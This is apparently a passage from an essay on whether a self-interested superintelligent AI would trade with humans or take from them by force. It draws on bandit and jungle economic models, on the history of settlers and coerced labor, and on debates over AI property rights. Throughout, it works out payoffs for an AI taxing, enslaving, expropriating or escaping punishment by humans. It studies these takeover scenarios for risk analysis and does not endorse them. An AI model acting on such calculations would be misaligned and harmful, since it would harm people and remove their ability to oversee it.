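Olson compared a settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf preying on elk. But ranchers also slaughter cattle, and may sell the whole herd if the land would earn more under crops.

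Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson assumes a settled bandit behaves much like a profit-maximizer, and cites Stalin and Mao as rulers who didn't. A calculating AI might fit Olson's theory better than they did, provided it wanted people's output.

### Law and escape

The economist Henry Thompson (2025) applies Olson's idea to AI in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. Thompson's AI wants to make paperclips and cares nothing about people. It needs zinc, which people own. The letters in this table stand for what each side gains or loses:

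| What happens | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys zinc | E | e |
| The AI steals all the zinc, and people do nothing | S | −H |
| The AI steals, and people punish it | −P | −C |
| The AI takes only part of the zinc | T | −h |
| The AI goes on stealing after people have fled or lost the will to produce | s | −f if they fled, −H if they couldn't |

Thompson begins with an AI that people can still punish. The AI either buys the zinc or steals it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. If they do, they take back the zinc and might also fine the AI, limit its electricity or cut off its internet access. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punishment (S > E > −P). People will punish a theft if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating it (C < H). The AI foresees this and trades. If tolerating the theft leaves them better off (C > H),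 they won't punish it, so the AI steals.

Peace here depends on enforcement, as it does in Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs legal rights. Thompson accepts that people would leave some thefts unpunished, just as societies tolerate some crime. An AI that knew when people would find punishment worthwhile could therefore keep each theft just below that point.

Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong for anyone to punish, but equally strong AIs rule nearby. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. In each period the local AI can trade, steal everything or skim (take little enough that people stay). If it ever steals everything, people start moving production away and never come back. If people resisted, they would only add the cost C to their losses.

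Thompson assumes that the AI gains most from one complete theft (S), less from skimming (T), less again from robbing those who stay behind (s), and least from trade (E), so it never trades. It skims if it is patient and takes everything at once if it is not. Competition among AIs limits how much each one takes, but none of them pays for it. Competition also protects only people who can take their livelihoods with them, which a farmer can't do with a field.

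### A sole ruler

In Thompson's third case, one AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. It can trade, steal everything or tax. Taxing leaves people just enough that producing is still worthwhile. If the AI steals everything, people lose their reason to produce, and it collects only s in each later period. The ranking is again S > T > s > E, so the AI never trades here either.

Its choice between taxing and stealing depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value it now places on receiving one unit a period later. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values a payoff of 100 in the next period as much as 90 today. Over all periods, the two policies are worth:

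- Taxing: T/(1 − δ)
- Stealing everything: S + δs/(1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good as seizing when δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. The left side is the discounted future loot the AI loses by seizing, and the right side is the extra it gains by taking everything now.

Suppose that seizing everything is worth 100 now and 10 in every later period, while taxing is worth 30 in every period. Taxing is worth at least as much overall if the discount factor δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient enough, because a digital mind with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies ahead of it. Thompson also warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more likely to plunder.

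These figures assume that seized resources yield little once people have lost heart. But the AI might put its own machines in the mines and earn 40 a period from them:

| Policy | Total value if δ = 0.5 | If δ = 0.9 | If δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxing (30 a period) | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Seizing (100 now, then 10 a period) | 110 | 190 | 1,090 |
| Seizing and running the mines itself (100 now, then 40 a period) | 140 | 460 | 4,060 |

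However patient the AI is, it now does better by seizing than by taxing, because seizing brings it more in the first period and in every later one. Patience can favor taxing only if T is larger than s, meaning that people produce more for the AI than it could get from their resources without them.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a shortsighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape. The mines example shows that a farsighted AI could also take everything. Thompson rules this out by assuming that human output stays useful, since the AI's processing power might be better used for interstellar engineering than for zinc. This is again the argument from comparative advantage, which, as with the meals and machine parts, doesn't show that people's work is worth more to the AI than the land and energy that support them.

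An AI might also be less patient than Thompson expects, even without a natural lifespan. If it could earn more than about 29 percent a period by investing what it seized, it would prefer 100 now to 30 a period even in the original example. An AI whose resources doubled every period would have a δ of 0.5. So an AI might be most tempted to plunder people while it was growing quickly, and have more reason to tax them once its growth slowed.

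A defender of Rand could dispute the ranking that puts trade last. Rand thought that force cripples the minds that create wealth, so free people might produce far more than taxed ones. If trading with free people earned the AI 35 a period, trade would beat a tax worth 30. But an AI can both tax people and trade with them. It would give up taxes only if even a very small tax cost the AI more than it raised.

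An AI might do best by trading without taxing if any tax at all made people fear a larger one. Olson noted that subjects can never fully trust an autocrat's promise not to confiscate their property, because nobody can enforce it. Thompson suggests that an AI might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, if people would produce enough more in return. A superintelligence would find this difficult, since people would have to believe that it couldn't break the commitment. It would have the same problem with a promise never to tax.

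### Selling on credit

Thompson's last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many strong AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc. It has no stake in what people produce later, so it seems certain to take everything. But people move first and can choose not to make anything worth stealing. Thompson takes this idea from a study of how African producers traded with bandits.

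If people produce a large surplus, the AI steals it and gets S. If they make only enough to live on, the AI has three options:

- It can steal their small stocks, which brings s.
- It can ignore them and look for zinc elsewhere, which brings I.
- It can pay now for zinc that they will make later. This brings E, multiplied by a discount factor β because the AI has to wait.

Thompson now assumes that S > E > I > s for the AI. People most prefer a sale, then keeping a large surplus, then living undisturbed at subsistence, then losing small stocks, and least of all losing a large surplus. They therefore produce only enough for subsistence and wait for an offer. The AI pays in advance if βE ≥ I, that is, if β ≥ I/E. People then deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise return and take what little they have.

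If trade is worth 20 to the AI and its best alternative is worth 15, it trades when its patience, β, is at least 0.75. If the alternative improves to 25, even a perfectly patient AI ignores people. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a billionaire who wants a cookie but can buy it for less elsewhere. An AI building its own mines and factories would keep improving its alternative.

Thompson's AI lets the people it ignores keep what they have only because robbing people who own almost nothing isn't worth the energy and attention. People can refuse to produce zinc, but the land under their houses already exists. If that land were worth more to the AI than both trade and its best alternative, the AI would take it no matter what people planned to produce.

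The case also leaves out that an AI able to come back to collect a debt can also come back to punish people who refuse to work. Withholding output therefore works best against an AI that can't easily watch people or force them to work.

Thompson also ranks trade differently here, placing it above robbing people who produce only for subsistence. Under a sole ruler, trade ranked below robbing people who had lost the will to produce. The reason for the difference is unclear, since both groups have little to steal. With the earlier ranking, the AI would take even their small stocks before it paid for anything.

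### The jungle economy

Thompson mostly considers AIs that are already dominant. An earlier paper examines whether an AI would choose to become dominant, using a model of an economy that runs entirely on force.

In that model, from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), everyone is ranked by strength. Anyone can take anything from a weaker person without any loss to themselves, and nobody forms alliances. The economy settles when nobody wants anything a weaker person holds. In the simplest version, the strongest person takes whatever they like best, the second strongest chooses from what remains, and so on.

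The weak end up with something only because Piccione and Rubinstein assume a limit on how much each person can consume. They point out that without this limit, the strongest would get everything. The limit makes sense for food and shelter, but it wouldn't apply to an AI that always wanted more control over reality, as Rand thought a productive person should.

Under standard assumptions, the jungle is efficient in the economist's sense that nobody can become better off unless someone else becomes worse off. In one of the examples, merchants want houses that belong to a chief. The richest merchant gets the best choice of house in a market, and the strongest gets it in the jungle. If the same merchants are both rich and strong, the houses end up in the same hands either way. An argument that trade is efficient therefore doesn't show that a strong party has reason to prefer it to force. (Piccione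 and Rubinstein add that efficiency is less certain once people have to produce the goods.)

The economist Joshua Gans (2018) put a paperclip-making AI into this jungle in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it takes everything. An AI that doesn't start out strong can still do this by taking from the weakest people first and using what it gains to become strong enough to take from the next, as long as each increase in power uses fewer resources than it brings within reach.

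Gans then adds an assumption that reverses the result. Suppose the AI can gain this kind of power only by building another AI that specializes in gaining power. The new AI would be stronger than its maker and would have a different goal, so it would take its maker's resources too. The paperclip AI foresees that it would end up with no paperclips, so it doesn't build the other AI. It stays weak and has to get resources through voluntary trade.

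Gans discusses two ways this could fail. The AI might give the new AI the goal of handing over whatever it seized. Gans doubts this would work, because the new AI could never be sure it had finished its job and might keep gathering power. The AI might also increase its own power without creating a separate agent and keep its original goal as it changed, in which case it would take everything.

A superintelligence would probably be better than people at building AIs that shared its goals, so it might avoid the problem. Still, Gans gives a good reason for an AI to be cautious while it is gaining power. An AI that was already dominant wouldn't have that reason, and Thompson explicitly assumes an AI strong enough to control any agents it creates.

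### Taking from a place the AI doesn't care about

In Gans's jungle, as in the original, using force against the weak takes no resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016), models an AI whose actions do require resources. They divide the universe into regions, and humans live in one of them. An AI is "indifferent" to a region if it doesn't care about anything that happens there as an end in itself. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in a region that returns all the resources it uses and adds new ones. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

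Suppose an AI is indifferent to what happens in the region where humans live, and resources from that region would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, even after counting the resources it spends to get them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan for the AI then includes taking resources from the human region. The result also holds if the AI cares a little about what happens there, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose in that region.

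The theorem responds to the hope that an AI would leave people alone because space has so much more to offer. The AI can collect resources both in space and on Earth. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, each square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. An indifferent AI would leave these resources alone only if collecting them took more resources than it yielded.

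But the theorem doesn't specify how the AI would get the resources. Buying something from people also counts as drawing resources from their region, if the AI gets back at least as many resources as it gives up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an AI would trade only as long as it gained more by trading than by using force. Mark Waser had argued in 2008 that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are useful for most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this holds only while trade is the easiest way for an AI to get resources from people, which they think is a reasonable assumption only if the AI isn't much more powerful than the whole human race.

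They also assume that their AI always finds the best plan, which they acknowledge no real system could do. A real AI might overlook an opportunity, or pass one up because it wasn't sure of the risks. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that the idea may not predict much because an agent can't always rank its options by power. For example, an AI that seized a valley might gain energy but lose the engineers who maintain its chip factories.

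### What a calculating egoist would do

A rational egoist would therefore choose between trade and force case by case, depending mainly on whether it needed what people produce, how much it would lose by using force, and how much it could gain by using people's resources itself.

If a dominant AI didn't need human output, it would have no reason to tax people. Olson observed that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile. People might be equally unprofitable to an advanced AI, which would then either leave them alone or take what they had.

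A self-sufficient AI might also harm people without wanting anything they owned, for example by polluting their air. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to do less damage, and that greater harm would give them a stronger reason to find a way to pay. But they would still need something the AI wanted and couldn't take.

The cost of force probably falls as the gap in strength grows. Rubinstein notes that when everyone knows who is stronger, the weaker side can be persuaded to give up its goods without a fight. An AI's patience protects people only while they use their resources better than it could. Otherwise, a patient AI might seize those resources even at a high cost. Suppose that seizing the mines costs 90, so the AI clears only 10 in the first period but then earns 40 a period by running them itself. Taxing still brings 30 a period. An AI with a δ below two-thirds would tax people,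 but a more patient one would seize the mines because it would have longer to recover the cost.

An AI whose abilities grew steadily might therefore trade with people at first, while it needed their work and they could still resist. Once they couldn't resist, it would tax them for as long as their work was worth more to it than their land and energy. After that, it would seize whatever was worth the effort of taking. It might skip taxation if it learned to replace human workers before it became strong enough to rule them.

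### Why paying tribute isn't trade

The humans Thompson describes are much better off being taxed by an AI than being killed by it, and a patient ruler would have reason to protect them. Thompson ends by comparing the AI's self-interest to that of Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who feed us because they profit from it. But Smith's butcher has to offer customers something they would rather have than their money, while an AI that taxes people only has to leave them enough to go on working.

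The arrangement therefore violates Rand's trader principle even if people receive roads, medicine and protection in return. They pay under threat and aren't free to judge the bargain for themselves and refuse it.

Slavery fits the same model. Thompson points out that a patient AI that owned people would give them food, health care and education whenever this raised the total it could extract from them, and would have no reason for pointless cruelty. But it would also have no reason to look after people too old or ill to produce as much as their care would use up. It might also decide how many children people could have, as a rancher decides the size of a herd. Rand held that each person's life is an end in itself, but even a comfortable slave's life would be a means to the AI's ends.

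Letting people accept or refuse the AI's offers would not be enough either if it had already used force. *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Harold Houba and Roland Iwan Luttens, 2025) extends the jungle model so that a stronger party can take some goods and then trade. In the paper's example, the weaker party starts with four units each of two goods, and the stronger party can take many of them but not all. If the stronger party had no bargaining power, it would take the mix it liked best, two units of one good and two and two-thirds of the other.

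If the stronger party could dictate the terms of the later trade, however, it would take one unit of the first good and all four of the second. It doesn't want to keep that mix, but the weaker party, left with none of the second good, will give up a lot to get some. The stronger party then sells back three-quarters of a unit of the second good for two and a quarter units of the first. It ends up with three and a quarter units of each, and the weaker party has three-quarters of a unit of each, which it likes no better than what it had after the theft.

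The weaker party agrees to this sale and loses nothing by it. An AI could do the same by seizing all the power stations and then selling electricity for labor. Each sale would be voluntary on its own, but people would be buying back what the AI had taken from them.

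## What strong parties have done to weak ones

Economists chose the payoffs in the models of bandits and jungles. They have also studied real cases in which one side could often take what it wanted, and tried to explain why it sometimes paid instead.

### Treaties and battles in the United States

Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked in *Raid or Trade?* why white settlers and Native Americans fought more as time went on, although war harmed both. In their model, as The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains it, each side weighs the losses and effort of fighting against those of negotiating. Better weapons make fighting easier, while clear land rights help negotiation because the buyer knows whom to pay.

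Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties stopped.

Anderson and McChesney attributed much of this to the growth of a standing army. Earlier, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or call on a local militia. Once the army had grown, they could lobby Washington to send soldiers. Commanders had reasons to agree, since wars justified a large force and officers such as George Custer needed battles to win promotion.

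Candela and Geloso's *Trade or raid* (2020) restates the argument in terms of who pays. A side gains by trading when fighting would cost it more than its winnings plus the cost of making a deal. But a war that costs a population more than it gains can still benefit the few people who get the land. Suppose ten settlers want a valley that its owners would sell for $50, and a war to take it would cost $300. If the settlers have to pay for the war, they buy the valley. If a thousand taxpayers, including the settlers, share the bill equally, the settlers pay only $3 in total, so they prefer the war.

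The timing fits this explanation only roughly. Reason dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s and The American Conservative to the years after the Civil War, but Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the mostly peaceful period at about 1830, so the army came too late to have started the change. The white population also grew from under three million in 1780 to tens of millions, and the Plains nations followed bison herds, which made it harder to establish who owned what.

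Native Americans were also stronger at first. Thomas Jefferson complained in 1792 that a few intruders on Indian land could start a war costing other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth, and he preferred to send soldiers against the intruders. Some Americans were already tempted to start wars that others would pay for, but the government was too weak to fight such wars cheaply.

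### The Acadian exception

Candela and Geloso test the argument on Acadia, a group of French settlements around the Bay of Fundy in what is now eastern Canada. The settlers lived beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century without the wars that broke out elsewhere. By 1755 there were about 16,000 settlers and no more than 2,500 Mi'kmaq.

Neither France nor Britain, which took over in 1713, governed Acadia closely. Settlers who wanted a war would have had to persuade parish assemblies, which usually decided almost unanimously, and then fight it themselves. By contrast, France sent 1,200 soldiers to Quebec in 1665, when 3,215 colonists lived there. The soldiers campaigned against the Mohawks, and taxpayers across the French empire paid for it.

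Trade alone doesn't explain the Acadian peace. The Mi'kmaq trapped furs and the Acadians resold them, so both sides gained, but settlers and Native Americans fought often in regions whose fur trade was more than twenty times as large. Candela and Geloso conclude that comparative advantage was not enough to keep the peace. This weakens the case that it would restrain an AI, which would probably gain far less from human work than fur traders gained from trappers.

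Peace with the Acadians also ended when someone else paid for an attack on them. Settlers in New England and Nova Scotia wanted their farms, and in 1755 British forces deported at least 7,000 Acadians. Massachusetts had pushed for the deportation, and London ended up paying for it despite having explicitly disapproved.

A single dominant AI would resemble the Acadians in having no taxpayers to share the cost of its wars. But paying for your own wars restrains you only if they are expensive. If machines could take the valley for $3, the AI would choose war over a $50 purchase even if it paid the full $3 itself. An AI that had armed itself against rival AIs would already have the equivalent of a standing army, and using it against people might add little expense. An AI could also get some people to fight others. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire with a small Spanish force and many thousands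 of Indigenous allies.

The Acadians also avoided competing for land. They built dykes about five feet high to drain coastal marshes and left the wooded uplands, which would have made good farmland, to the Mi'kmaq. An AI could similarly build in deserts or in space. Candela and Geloso add that the dykes committed the settlers to peace, because nobody would have made such an investment if raiding had been more profitable. An AI would otherwise have every reason to put its wealth out of people's reach, but it might keep some where they could damage it, to make a promise of peace believable.

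### The price of land under threat

Counting treaties makes the early period look more like free trade than it was. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested a theory of bargaining under threat on treaties between the US government and Native Americans, and concluded that the government used its superior military strength to reduce the prices it paid for land.

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object that raiding and trading were never the only two options. Their model has four steps:

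1. The settlers choose how much violence to use in advance. This includes threats, and settling in ways that spread disease and drive off game.
2. The Indigenous people choose how strongly to resist.
3. The settlers offer a payment for the land.
4. The Indigenous people accept the offer or go to war.

The settlers use violence at the first step because it lets them pay less at the third. They use less violence when they would lose more by it, and more when resisting would do their victims greater harm. The model also implies that people who depend economically on the settlers are more likely to get an acceptable offer and less likely to face outright seizure. People who relied on an AI for food and medicine might likewise get an offer rather than an attack, but they could not hold out for a good one.

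A tally of treaties and battles can count a forced removal as trade, and the Treaty of New Echota is an extreme case. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed away the tribe's land in the Southeast. Most Cherokee rejected the treaty, and the army forced them to move to what is now Oklahoma. Candela and Geloso cite an estimate that public spending on the removal equaled 3 percent of US output in 1830.

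An AI could lower prices in the same way, for example by cutting a valley's power lines before offering to buy the land. The more easily it could do this, the weaker a signed contract would be as evidence that people had really agreed.

### Caravans and credit in west central Africa

Thompson's case of selling on credit comes from Leeson (2007). *Trading with Bandits* uses the reports of about 20 European travelers, some of them traders, who visited west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, traveled inland to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export. They controlled the supply of guns, most villages had no defenses, and a caravan that raided one could escape to the coast. One traveler wrote that caravans profited by robbery wherever people had no guns.

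Yet by the end of the century, producers in the remote interior supplied exports through Angola worth close to $4 million a year. They managed this by leaving the rubber, wax and ivory uncollected until a trader had paid, so that a raider would find little to steal. They asked to be paid in goods such as tobacco, alcohol and cloth, which they mostly used up before anyone could take them back. Delivery could take months or years, and until then the trader had a reason to keep the villagers alive and to deter other caravans from attacking them.

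This trade still had force behind it. When one chief couldn't repay a debt, the trader seized ten men and ten goats.

Leeson's best evidence that credit made the difference is when travelers mentioned it. They rarely did so in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade, but often did in the second half, after the abolition of the slave trade in Angola in 1836 and of slavery itself in 1858. This timing fits his account because villagers could leave rubber in the forest but couldn't make themselves unavailable to slave traders. But most of Leeson's sources date from the later period, so the lack of earlier references is weaker evidence than it might seem.

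Some villages held their wealth in livestock and slaves, so they couldn't avoid having plenty to steal. Patient caravans would still trade with them, but impatient ones would plunder them. Leeson argues that these villages protected themselves by charging the patient caravans a fee, called tribute, for permission to trade. If trading is worth 18 to a patient caravan and plundering is worth 12, the village can charge up to 6. If one caravan in three plunders the village and causes a loss of 9, a fee of 4.5 from each of the other two covers the loss.

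Tribute worked like insurance, because the patient caravans paid for the damage the impatient ones did. People facing many AIs might be able to do something similar, but people facing only one would have no other AI to charge for the damage it did.

Credit protected the villagers because the caravans relied on them to gather the goods and didn't stay to supervise. Neither condition would hold for long with an advanced AI, which could gather the goods itself. The history of the neighboring Congo suggests what can happen when the stronger party stays. In the 1890s, agents of King Leopold II of Belgium, who ruled the Congo as his private possession, made villagers collect wild rubber by taking hostages and punishing those who failed to deliver enough, so leaving the rubber in the forest no longer protected them.

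### When employers use force

In the Congo, the stronger party wanted labor more than existing goods. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, write that force or the threat of it played a central part in most labor transactions through much of history. They built a mathematical model to explain when employers rely on coercion.

A free worker accepts a job only if it is better than the alternatives. An employer can get a worker to accept by improving the job or by making refusal worse. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call the means of making refusal worse "guns". In their model, coerced workers work harder, but they always lose more than the employer gains. An employer who cares only about his own gain may use force anyway.

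Employers have less reason to use force when workers have better alternatives. A worker with good prospects elsewhere is harder to push, so the employer settles for less effort and has less use for guns. People dealing with an AI would have such alternatives only if they could live on their own land or work for someone else. If the AI controlled most land and energy, people who refused its offers could starve even if it never threatened anyone.

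A shortage of workers can lead employers to use more coercion or less. It raises the price of what each worker produces, which makes forcing people to work more profitable. The economist Evsey Domar used this effect to explain serfdom, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky connect their result to his. But a shortage also gives workers better offers elsewhere, which makes force less profitable. After the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population, serfdom declined in much of the west, but lords in the east later tightened it. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, a shortage increases coercion only if its effect on prices is larger than its effect on workers' alternatives.

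AI would make labor more abundant, because it could add workers by copying itself. By the same reasoning, this abundance would reduce coercion only if it lowered the value of human work by more than it worsened people's alternatives. That could easily happen, but the AI would then refrain from forcing people to work because it had little use for their labor.

Although Rand argued that force cripples the minds that produce wealth, in the model force makes people produce more. But the model also partly supports her, because it predicts that force works less well in jobs that require workers to invest in skills or relationships specific to one employer. Workers have little reason to make that investment if the employer can take the return. An AI that needed engineers to master its unusual machines would therefore have a good reason to pay them well, until it could train other AIs to do the work.

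### Land, labor and motives

Caravans needed people to gather rubber, and employers needed workers. Settlers in North America mainly wanted Native Americans' land, and those who wanted to farm it themselves had a reason to remove the people living there. Their relation to Native Americans is therefore closer to that of a self-sufficient AI to humans. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo quote a definition of settler colonialism as "the pursuit of land, not just labor or resources". In Mexico and Peru, Spanish conquerors found dense farming populations and lived largely on their tribute and labor. Disease and forced work killed enormous numbers there too, but the conquerors had a reason to keep people on the land.

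The difference in ability was also small in all these cases. Native Americans bought guns and used them well, and the Mi'kmaq moved faster than the Acadians and knew the country better. People facing a superintelligence couldn't make up the difference by buying a better weapon. If peace among humans often depended on the weaker side being able to do some damage, these histories probably make the prospects for peace with an AI look better than they are.

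An Objectivist would point out that few of the strong parties were rational egoists in Rand's sense. Many acted from racial contempt or a wish for glory, and the settlers who called in the army were spending other people's taxes. Anderson and McChesney's explanation partly suits Objectivism, since they blame much of the violence on a government that let some people take land at others' expense. But the cost of fighting, rather than a principle against force, had kept earlier settlers peaceful, and many stopped buying land when that cost fell.

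The settlers generally did not ruin themselves either. Many farmed the land productively, and their descendants became some of the richest people in the world. An Objectivist could say that they prospered through work rather than conquest (Rand defended European settlement of the continent), but they needed land to work on, and they or their government had often taken it by force. Like them, a capable AI could be productive and still gain by using force.

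Some restraint on the strong came from people who weren't calculating their own advantage. British pressure did a good deal to end the Angolan slave trade, and campaigners in Britain had argued that slavery was wrong whether or not it was profitable. The end of the trade helped make credit an effective protection. The caravans' own interests hadn't led them to give up the trade, and some kept selling slaves illegally after the ban.

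## Whether other powerful agents give an AI reason to respect human rights

People who can't punish an AI might still be safe if other AIs would punish it for harming them. Many weak people already rely on this kind of protection. An elderly homeowner couldn't fight off a gang, but the gang would have to deal with the police. In *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compared living alongside far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbors who obey the law and respect their property. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on what they owned if robots kept the peace with them under the same law robots used among themselves.

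On this view, people wouldn't need to do any work an AI would pay for, but other AIs would need a reason to protect them. Rand wrote in 1963 that a free nation has the right to invade a dictatorship but no duty to sacrifice itself by doing so. By the same reasoning, an egoist AI would defend people only if it benefited. It might defend them because it distrusted an AI that robbed them, feared becoming the next victim, or relied on the law that the robbery broke.

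### Reputation among AIs

An AI that robs people may show other AIs that it would rob them too. If they then refuse to deal with it, it could lose far more in trade than it gained from the theft.

Reputation can work without courts. In Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib, a law professor, said that it works best in tight communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and less well between strangers. A few powerful AIs that expected to trade with each other for centuries would be such a community.

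An AI that stole from people would lose other AIs' trust only if they took the theft as a sign of how it would treat them. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they probably wouldn't. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that he steals from his neighbors. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds, so they wouldn't have to guess. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, doubts that inspection would be enough, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He expects AIs to still judge each other partly by past behavior.

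An AI that robbed humans would reveal little about itself to other AIs that already took it for a rational egoist. They would expect it to rob anyone it could rob safely, so they would learn only that humans were in that position. It would lose their trust only if they had believed that it never used force, even when force was safe.

An AI that left people alone when it could have profited from robbing them might give other AIs some evidence that it kept to its principles even when nobody could make it do so. But a predatory AI might also spare people just to earn a good reputation, and people would benefit from this pretense for as long as the reputation was worth more to it than their land.

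Assadi gives a historical example of a damaged reputation. When President Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokee, other tribes found it harder to take American offers seriously, which made later wars worse. Those tribes were in much the same position as the Cherokee. Similarly, an AI that broke its word to people would probably alarm weaker AIs more than its equals.

### The fear of being next

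In a follow-up essay, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson asks why the rest of society doesn't kill its retirees and take what they own. He answers that this is partly because such a crime is hard to organize, and partly because committing it once would make it easier to organize again, so everyone who joined in would have more reason to fear becoming the next victim.

Assadi makes the same argument about Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then worry about their own property, and would work and invest less.

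In Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi considers a world of AIs with different abilities. The weaker ones would expect newer models to make them obsolete, leaving them in the same position as people. Even the most capable AIs, which might have nothing to fear for themselves, could respect human rights because the weaker ones would otherwise strike or demand higher wages.

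This restrains an AI only if robbing people makes its own future noticeably worse. Suppose it would gain 10 by joining in, and would lose 100 if a stronger AI later robbed it. It should refuse only if joining in raises the chance of that robbery by more than 10 percentage points. If a stronger AI will rob it anyway, it loses nothing by joining in.

The effect could easily be smaller than that, because nothing an AI does now binds a stronger one later. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that commitment problems, in which neither side can guarantee what it will do in the future, are especially likely between AIs and humans. An older AI would have the same problem with its successors. A stronger successor would follow the older AI's example only if it too had someone to fear. An AI that knew it would always be the strongest would have no such reason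 to spare the second strongest. The second strongest would then gain nothing by setting a good example, and the same reasoning would apply to each weaker AI in turn, leaving none of them with this reason to spare humans.

Assadi replies that AIs may keep becoming obsolete indefinitely, since changes in fashion or in how companies work could displace them even after basic science was complete. Filan finds continued progress plausible but can also imagine that AIs will eventually get as much as possible out of each atom. An AI that expected stronger rivals might also seize people's land and energy to grow fast enough to stay ahead of them.

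Filan objects that if expecting to meet a stronger being gave the strong a reason to spare the weak, people who expect superhuman AI should stop killing pigs. He believes vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority. Assadi answers that pigs don't follow any rule against killing, whereas people can respect an AI's property in return. He adds that most people have never thought about how a future AI might judge them, while an AI could hardly avoid thinking about its successors. People seldom plan their meals strategically, so the example is weak evidence about rational egoists, but it does suggest that expecting a stronger agent isn't enough to produce restraint.

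### When the strong can stop at one victim

*Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007) models political power in societies where nobody can make binding promises, which helps to show when fear of being the next victim would protect people. In the model, a group can rule only if it is strong enough to defeat any challengers and no part of it could break away and rule in its place.

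Suppose that allies add their strengths together, and that a group wins if it has more than half of the total. The numbers in these two cases are invented:

| Strength of each AI | Strength of humans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 and 20 | 2 | The AIs spare people. Without people, the stronger AI could overpower the weaker one, so the weaker one won't help to remove them. |
| 12, 16 and 20 | 2 | The AIs rob people. Afterwards no two of them will attack the third, because the stronger of the two could then overpower its partner. |

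In the first case people are safe because the little strength they have decides which AI would win. In the second case the AIs still fear each other, but the balance among them doesn't depend on people, so this fear protects only the AIs. Having more AIs therefore doesn't necessarily make people safer. Real AIs might be less sure of each other's strength than the model assumes, however, and some might spare people rather than risk upsetting a balance they didn't fully understand.

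### Depending on the same law

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must secretly recruit a majority, and each person they approach has a reason to report them. Humans could then be safe even if they were powerless, as long as enough powerful AIs upheld the law.

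An example in Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* shows how much powerful allies could matter to humans. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 percent of the total, so both would do better by making a deal. But an AI that was 99 percent sure of winning a war that destroyed only 1 percent could expect about 98 percent, and would accept no less. Other AIs that sided with humans could make the odds even again.

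The rest of Salib and Goldstein's case relies on what people themselves can offer. In a three-round game in their appendix, destroying an opponent who doesn't attack is worth 10 and each round of honest trade is worth 4, so three rounds of trade are worth more than an attack. If a round of trade with people were worth only 0.01, it would take more than a thousand rounds to exceed the value of an attack. They accept that both peace and war are stable outcomes in their model, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Giving AIs legal rights early would help by showing them that people intended to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate.

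Assadi's version doesn't require AIs to want anything from people. AIs that had grown rich under the existing law would keep that law because they needed it to deal with each other, and people could live on rents and dividends. He cites the Bolsheviks' seizure of land and factories after 1917 as evidence of what happens when property becomes insecure. Industrial output fell by about 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

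The Bolsheviks were fighting a civil war, and much of what they took belonged to the people producing the food and goods. AIs that robbed people who no longer produced anything might do little damage to production. The nineteenth-century United States is a closer comparison. The government took land from Native Americans, and the law in the slave states treated millions of people as property, yet merchants still relied on contracts and land titles. A legal system can evidently exclude some people for generations and still work well for the rest.

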